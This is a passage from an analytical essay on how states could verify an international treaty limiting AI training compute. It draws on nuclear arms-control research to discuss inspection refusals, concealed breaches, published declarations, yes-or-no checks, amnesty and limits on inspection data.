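| Admits a breach, no false confessions | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| "Compliant", some false confessions | 80% | 85% | 48% |
| Admits a breach, some false confessions | 20% | 15% | 57% |

An inspector who considered only the penalty would treat the confession in the last row as proof, although it is little more reliable than a coin toss. American officials' praise for Huawei's chips in December 2025 could mislead in a similar way, because it looked like a reluctant admission but suited White House policy.

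### Reading a refusal

A state that turns inspectors away may be hiding something other than a breach, as Iraq was when it protected Saddam's palaces and security service. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such places, and that some American intelligence analysts suggested at the time that Iraq might be acting partly out of fear for the regime's safety.

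Outsiders should therefore ask what else is at the site when a state refuses an inspection. If Arland opens its commercial data centres to inspectors and refuses access only to the one it shares with its intelligence service, the refusal is weaker evidence of a breach than if the building held no other secrets. It is still some evidence, because a violator would sensibly put its forbidden training run in the building it had the best excuse for closing to inspectors.

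### Why a government may hide its rival's breach

Arland may have broken the limit even if no other government has said so, because a government that wants the rules to survive might keep quiet about a violation. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model an enforcer that learns of a violation another state can't see. The enforcer exposes the violator if doing so would make it back down. But if the violator won't back down and the other state would respond by breaking the rules too, the enforcer does better to hide what it knows.

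The other state might respond this way because the violation threatens it directly, or because it concludes that violations are more common than it had thought and that committing one would do less harm to its reputation. Carnegie and Carson call these the threat and pessimism mechanisms.

They examined 13 cases of secret nuclear programmes, relying heavily on declassified American documents. The United States concealed what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each, American officials thought that the country was unlikely to give up its programme and that other countries might seek weapons in response. They feared, for example, that publicity about Israel's bomb would lead Egypt and Syria to ask for Soviet nuclear protection. They also thought Brazil would resist pressure, but they didn't hide its programme, because Argentina was the only country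 likely to copy it and the two were already talking to each other.

All 13 cases fit the theory, but that doesn't prove that these fears caused the silence. Israel was a closer American partner than Brazil, and Carnegie and Carson accept that Washington had enough other reasons to keep quiet about Pakistan.

An enforcer's silence is less reassuring if it sometimes hides what it finds. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a breach and the enforcer detects 80% of breaches. Its silence would lower the chance of a breach to 17% if it exposed every breach it detected, but only to 38% if it hid half of them. Under an AI agreement, Washington or Beijing might stay quiet about a third country's forbidden model if it couldn't get rid of the model and feared that others would want one.

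An international body with no power to withhold its findings would avoid this problem. Carnegie and Carson treat the IAEA as such a monitor in one version of their model. But such a body would also have to publish the findings most likely to make other states break the rules.

### Why a compliant state may refuse to prove it

Inspectors can best check doubtful claims by going to look, but access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses or targets. In Coe and Vaynman's model of this trade-off, one state might arm and another monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to give, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

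If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, each side would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would therefore lose any military advantage by signing, and both would save the cost of arming.

Britain's behaviour between the world wars shows that a state may refuse inspections because it is weaker than it looks. The navy's leaders warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and said this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown France how little the promise was worth. Arland's defence ministry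 might object to a count of its chips for the same reason if it had led allies to believe it had more.

The great powers managed to limit battleships in those years because spies could watch a ship being built and no country had to admit inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that inspectors could have established the truth about Iraq if they had gone everywhere, as the Iraq Survey Group did after the invasion. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, and it is hard to imagine a government in power allowing that much access.

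### Is AI too widespread to inspect?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how widely armies and civilian industry use each technology. The first determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how many unrelated secrets they might see.

States have often managed to limit technologies that pose only one of these problems. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but an inspector at a power station learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Warships are part of a much larger industry but are easy to tell from cargo ships. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone". States failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons. They expect AI to fall into this zone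 and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable.

If they are right, the nuclear cases make inspections look easier than they would be for AI. But their forecast is mainly about the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI, which a compute limit doesn't require. A training run above 10^26 FLOP would break Arland's treaty whether it produced a weapon or a chatbot. Inspections could still expose unrelated secrets, since one data centre may serve companies, spies and soldiers.

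Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could restrict what they do with such technologies instead of what they have. Arland would then have no legal reason to understate its models' abilities, though it would have a reason to deny using them. But other states could respond only after the damage was done.

### Better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better technology lets inspectors learn more from less access, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) argues that it could narrow the room for agreement. The paper considers a treaty between the United States and China that allows large training runs only if the parties declare and monitor them. Software that spots an undeclared run can also be used to infer other information from harmless-looking records. For example, reports of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is, and a series of compliance reports may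 show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better software can reduce both the access inspectors need and the access a state can safely give. Suppose inspectors need 50 days a year at Arland's data centres, and Arland can safely allow 60. New software cuts this need to 40 days, but it also lets inspectors learn so much that Arland can now safely allow only 30. The new software has therefore ruled out an agreement that was possible before.

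Daley shows that this could happen but has no measurements to show how likely it is. The Cold War offers an example of the opposite. Coe and Vaynman find that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear forces in 1964, but succeeded in similar talks a few years later, once satellites could check missile silos from space. The satellites helped because neither side had to open its bases. An AI treaty would benefit in the same way from better outside evidence, such as heat or electricity use, but probably less from software that analyses a laboratory's own records.

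Governments also can't use technology to determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### Publishing the declarations

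A treaty could require every party to publish its declarations. Arland would then have to tell its rival and the inspector the same thing. This could keep it honest, because overstating its AI could make it look non-compliant to the inspector, and understating it could make it look weak to its rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a list of the chips a state owns is less sensitive than an account of what it does with them. A treaty could therefore require each country to publish its total number of chips, but not what the chips are used for or their addresses, which would be useful to an attacker.

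The argument for confidentiality is that it encourages states to share evidence. According to a 2021 review in Ethics & International Affairs, a later book by Carnegie and Carson uses interviews and data on 106 international organisations to argue that systems for protecting secrets increase an organisation's power to punish rule-breakers. Governments are presumably more willing to share intelligence about a violator if nobody will reveal how they got it. This is a reason to keep states' reports about each other confidential, but not necessarily their declarations about themselves.

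Publishing declarations also carries the risk that an admitted breach could lead other states to break the limit. Sharing declarations only among the parties wouldn't remove this risk, since the states most likely to react would be among them.

### Checks that answer only yes or no

Inspectors could use a check that shows only whether a state has respected the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union used something similar in their 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept this themselves. They later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing details of other missiles.

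*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes an equivalent for computing, in which a fixed test would run on a state's declared work without exposing the model. This could suit a state with weak AI, because it could prove that it was below the limit without showing how far below. The check would make the state's declarations more accurate, but the state could still exaggerate its strength to rivals.

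Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If inspectors could choose a new limit each time they ran the test, ten answers would be enough to pick out one value from about a thousand. The treaty would therefore have to fix the question in advance. Inspectors also can't use the test on a data centre that Arland hasn't declared, so they would still need some way to look for hidden ones.

A neutral organisation could run the check and report only the result, but both sides would have to trust that spies hadn't infiltrated it, the way they reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

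### Correcting old declarations without a penalty

A treaty could let states correct false declarations without a penalty, which would spare them the cheater's dilemma that Iraq faced. It would also make honest states' denials more believable, because fewer violators would be making the same claim. In the example at the start, if the offer reduced the share of violators who say "compliant" from 80% to 30%, the chance that a state saying "compliant" is in breach would be 23% instead of 44%.

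Forgiveness could make cheating more attractive. In Carnegie and Carson's model, a violator that returns to compliance after exposure escapes punishment. Under some conditions, a state therefore does just as well by cheating and then giving in as by obeying from the start. They assume that a state in this position obeys, but a real government might cheat.

A treaty could reduce this temptation by forgiving only what a state reports before anyone else finds it, and by deducting the excess compute from the state's future allowance. But if Arland has already trained a forbidden model, it may keep a copy of the model and what its engineers learned from training it. An amnesty would be safest when the treaty begins, covering chips and training runs from before a fixed date, because a state can't go back and cheat more in response to the offer.

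### Limits on what inspectors keep

States have long limited inspections by place and time. Egypt and Israel's peace treaty restricted inspections to certain zones, and inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set period. For AI, Daley wants limits on how long inspectors can keep data, and a way for the inspected state to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability".

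Rules on inspection data may be impossible to enforce fully, because inspectors can't easily prove they have deleted every copy. The rules also wouldn't stop an intelligence agency from combining official compliance reports with satellite images and company job advertisements. Daley notes that a state must worry about what future AI systems might discover in records that seem harmless today. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but they haven't shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government.

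These limits would probably help most between states that fear embarrassment or industrial espionage. They would help much less with Iran, which complains that inspections could help its enemies choose targets, since a single leaked location could be enough to do that.

### Promising not to exploit weakness

Arland might be more willing to reveal that it is weak if its rival promised not to take advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that promise may be worthless because inspections can change the rival's incentives. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 30 to the rival and attacking Arland is worth 20. The rival can then sincerely promise not to attack. But if inspections show it where every data centre is, the value of attacking may rise to 35, and the rival will want to break its promise.

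To make the promise believable, the parties have to change those numbers. If the rival would also lose trade worth 10 by attacking, the value of an attack would fall to 25 and the rival would keep the agreement. The parties could also limit access so that an attack was never worth more than 30. Inspecting both sides might help if each had something to lose, but an already powerful rival may have few weaknesses for Arland to find.

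Governments sometimes overestimate what inspections would expose. In the 1980s Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that admitting American inspectors would barely affect the balance of power. This conclusion helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible. Arland's leaders should likewise ask whether the officials who object to inspections are protecting the country or themselves.

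### Deterrence with legal weapons

A state has less reason to bluff about forbidden AI if it can deter its rivals with something the treaty allows, such as nuclear or conventional forces, strong cyber defences, or a good model trained below the limit. Allowing some AI capability could also make the treaty easier to monitor. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a country to 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a complete ban, because secretly building a few more matters less if the country already has 100.

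This won't help a state that has no legal deterrent, and such a state has the most reason to bluff. And if the parties keep lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve, a state can't rely for long on a model that is legal today.

A treaty that leaves states enough legal AI to deter their rivals also makes published declarations less reliable, because a violator can then claim to be both strong and compliant. Such a treaty would therefore depend more heavily on inspections.
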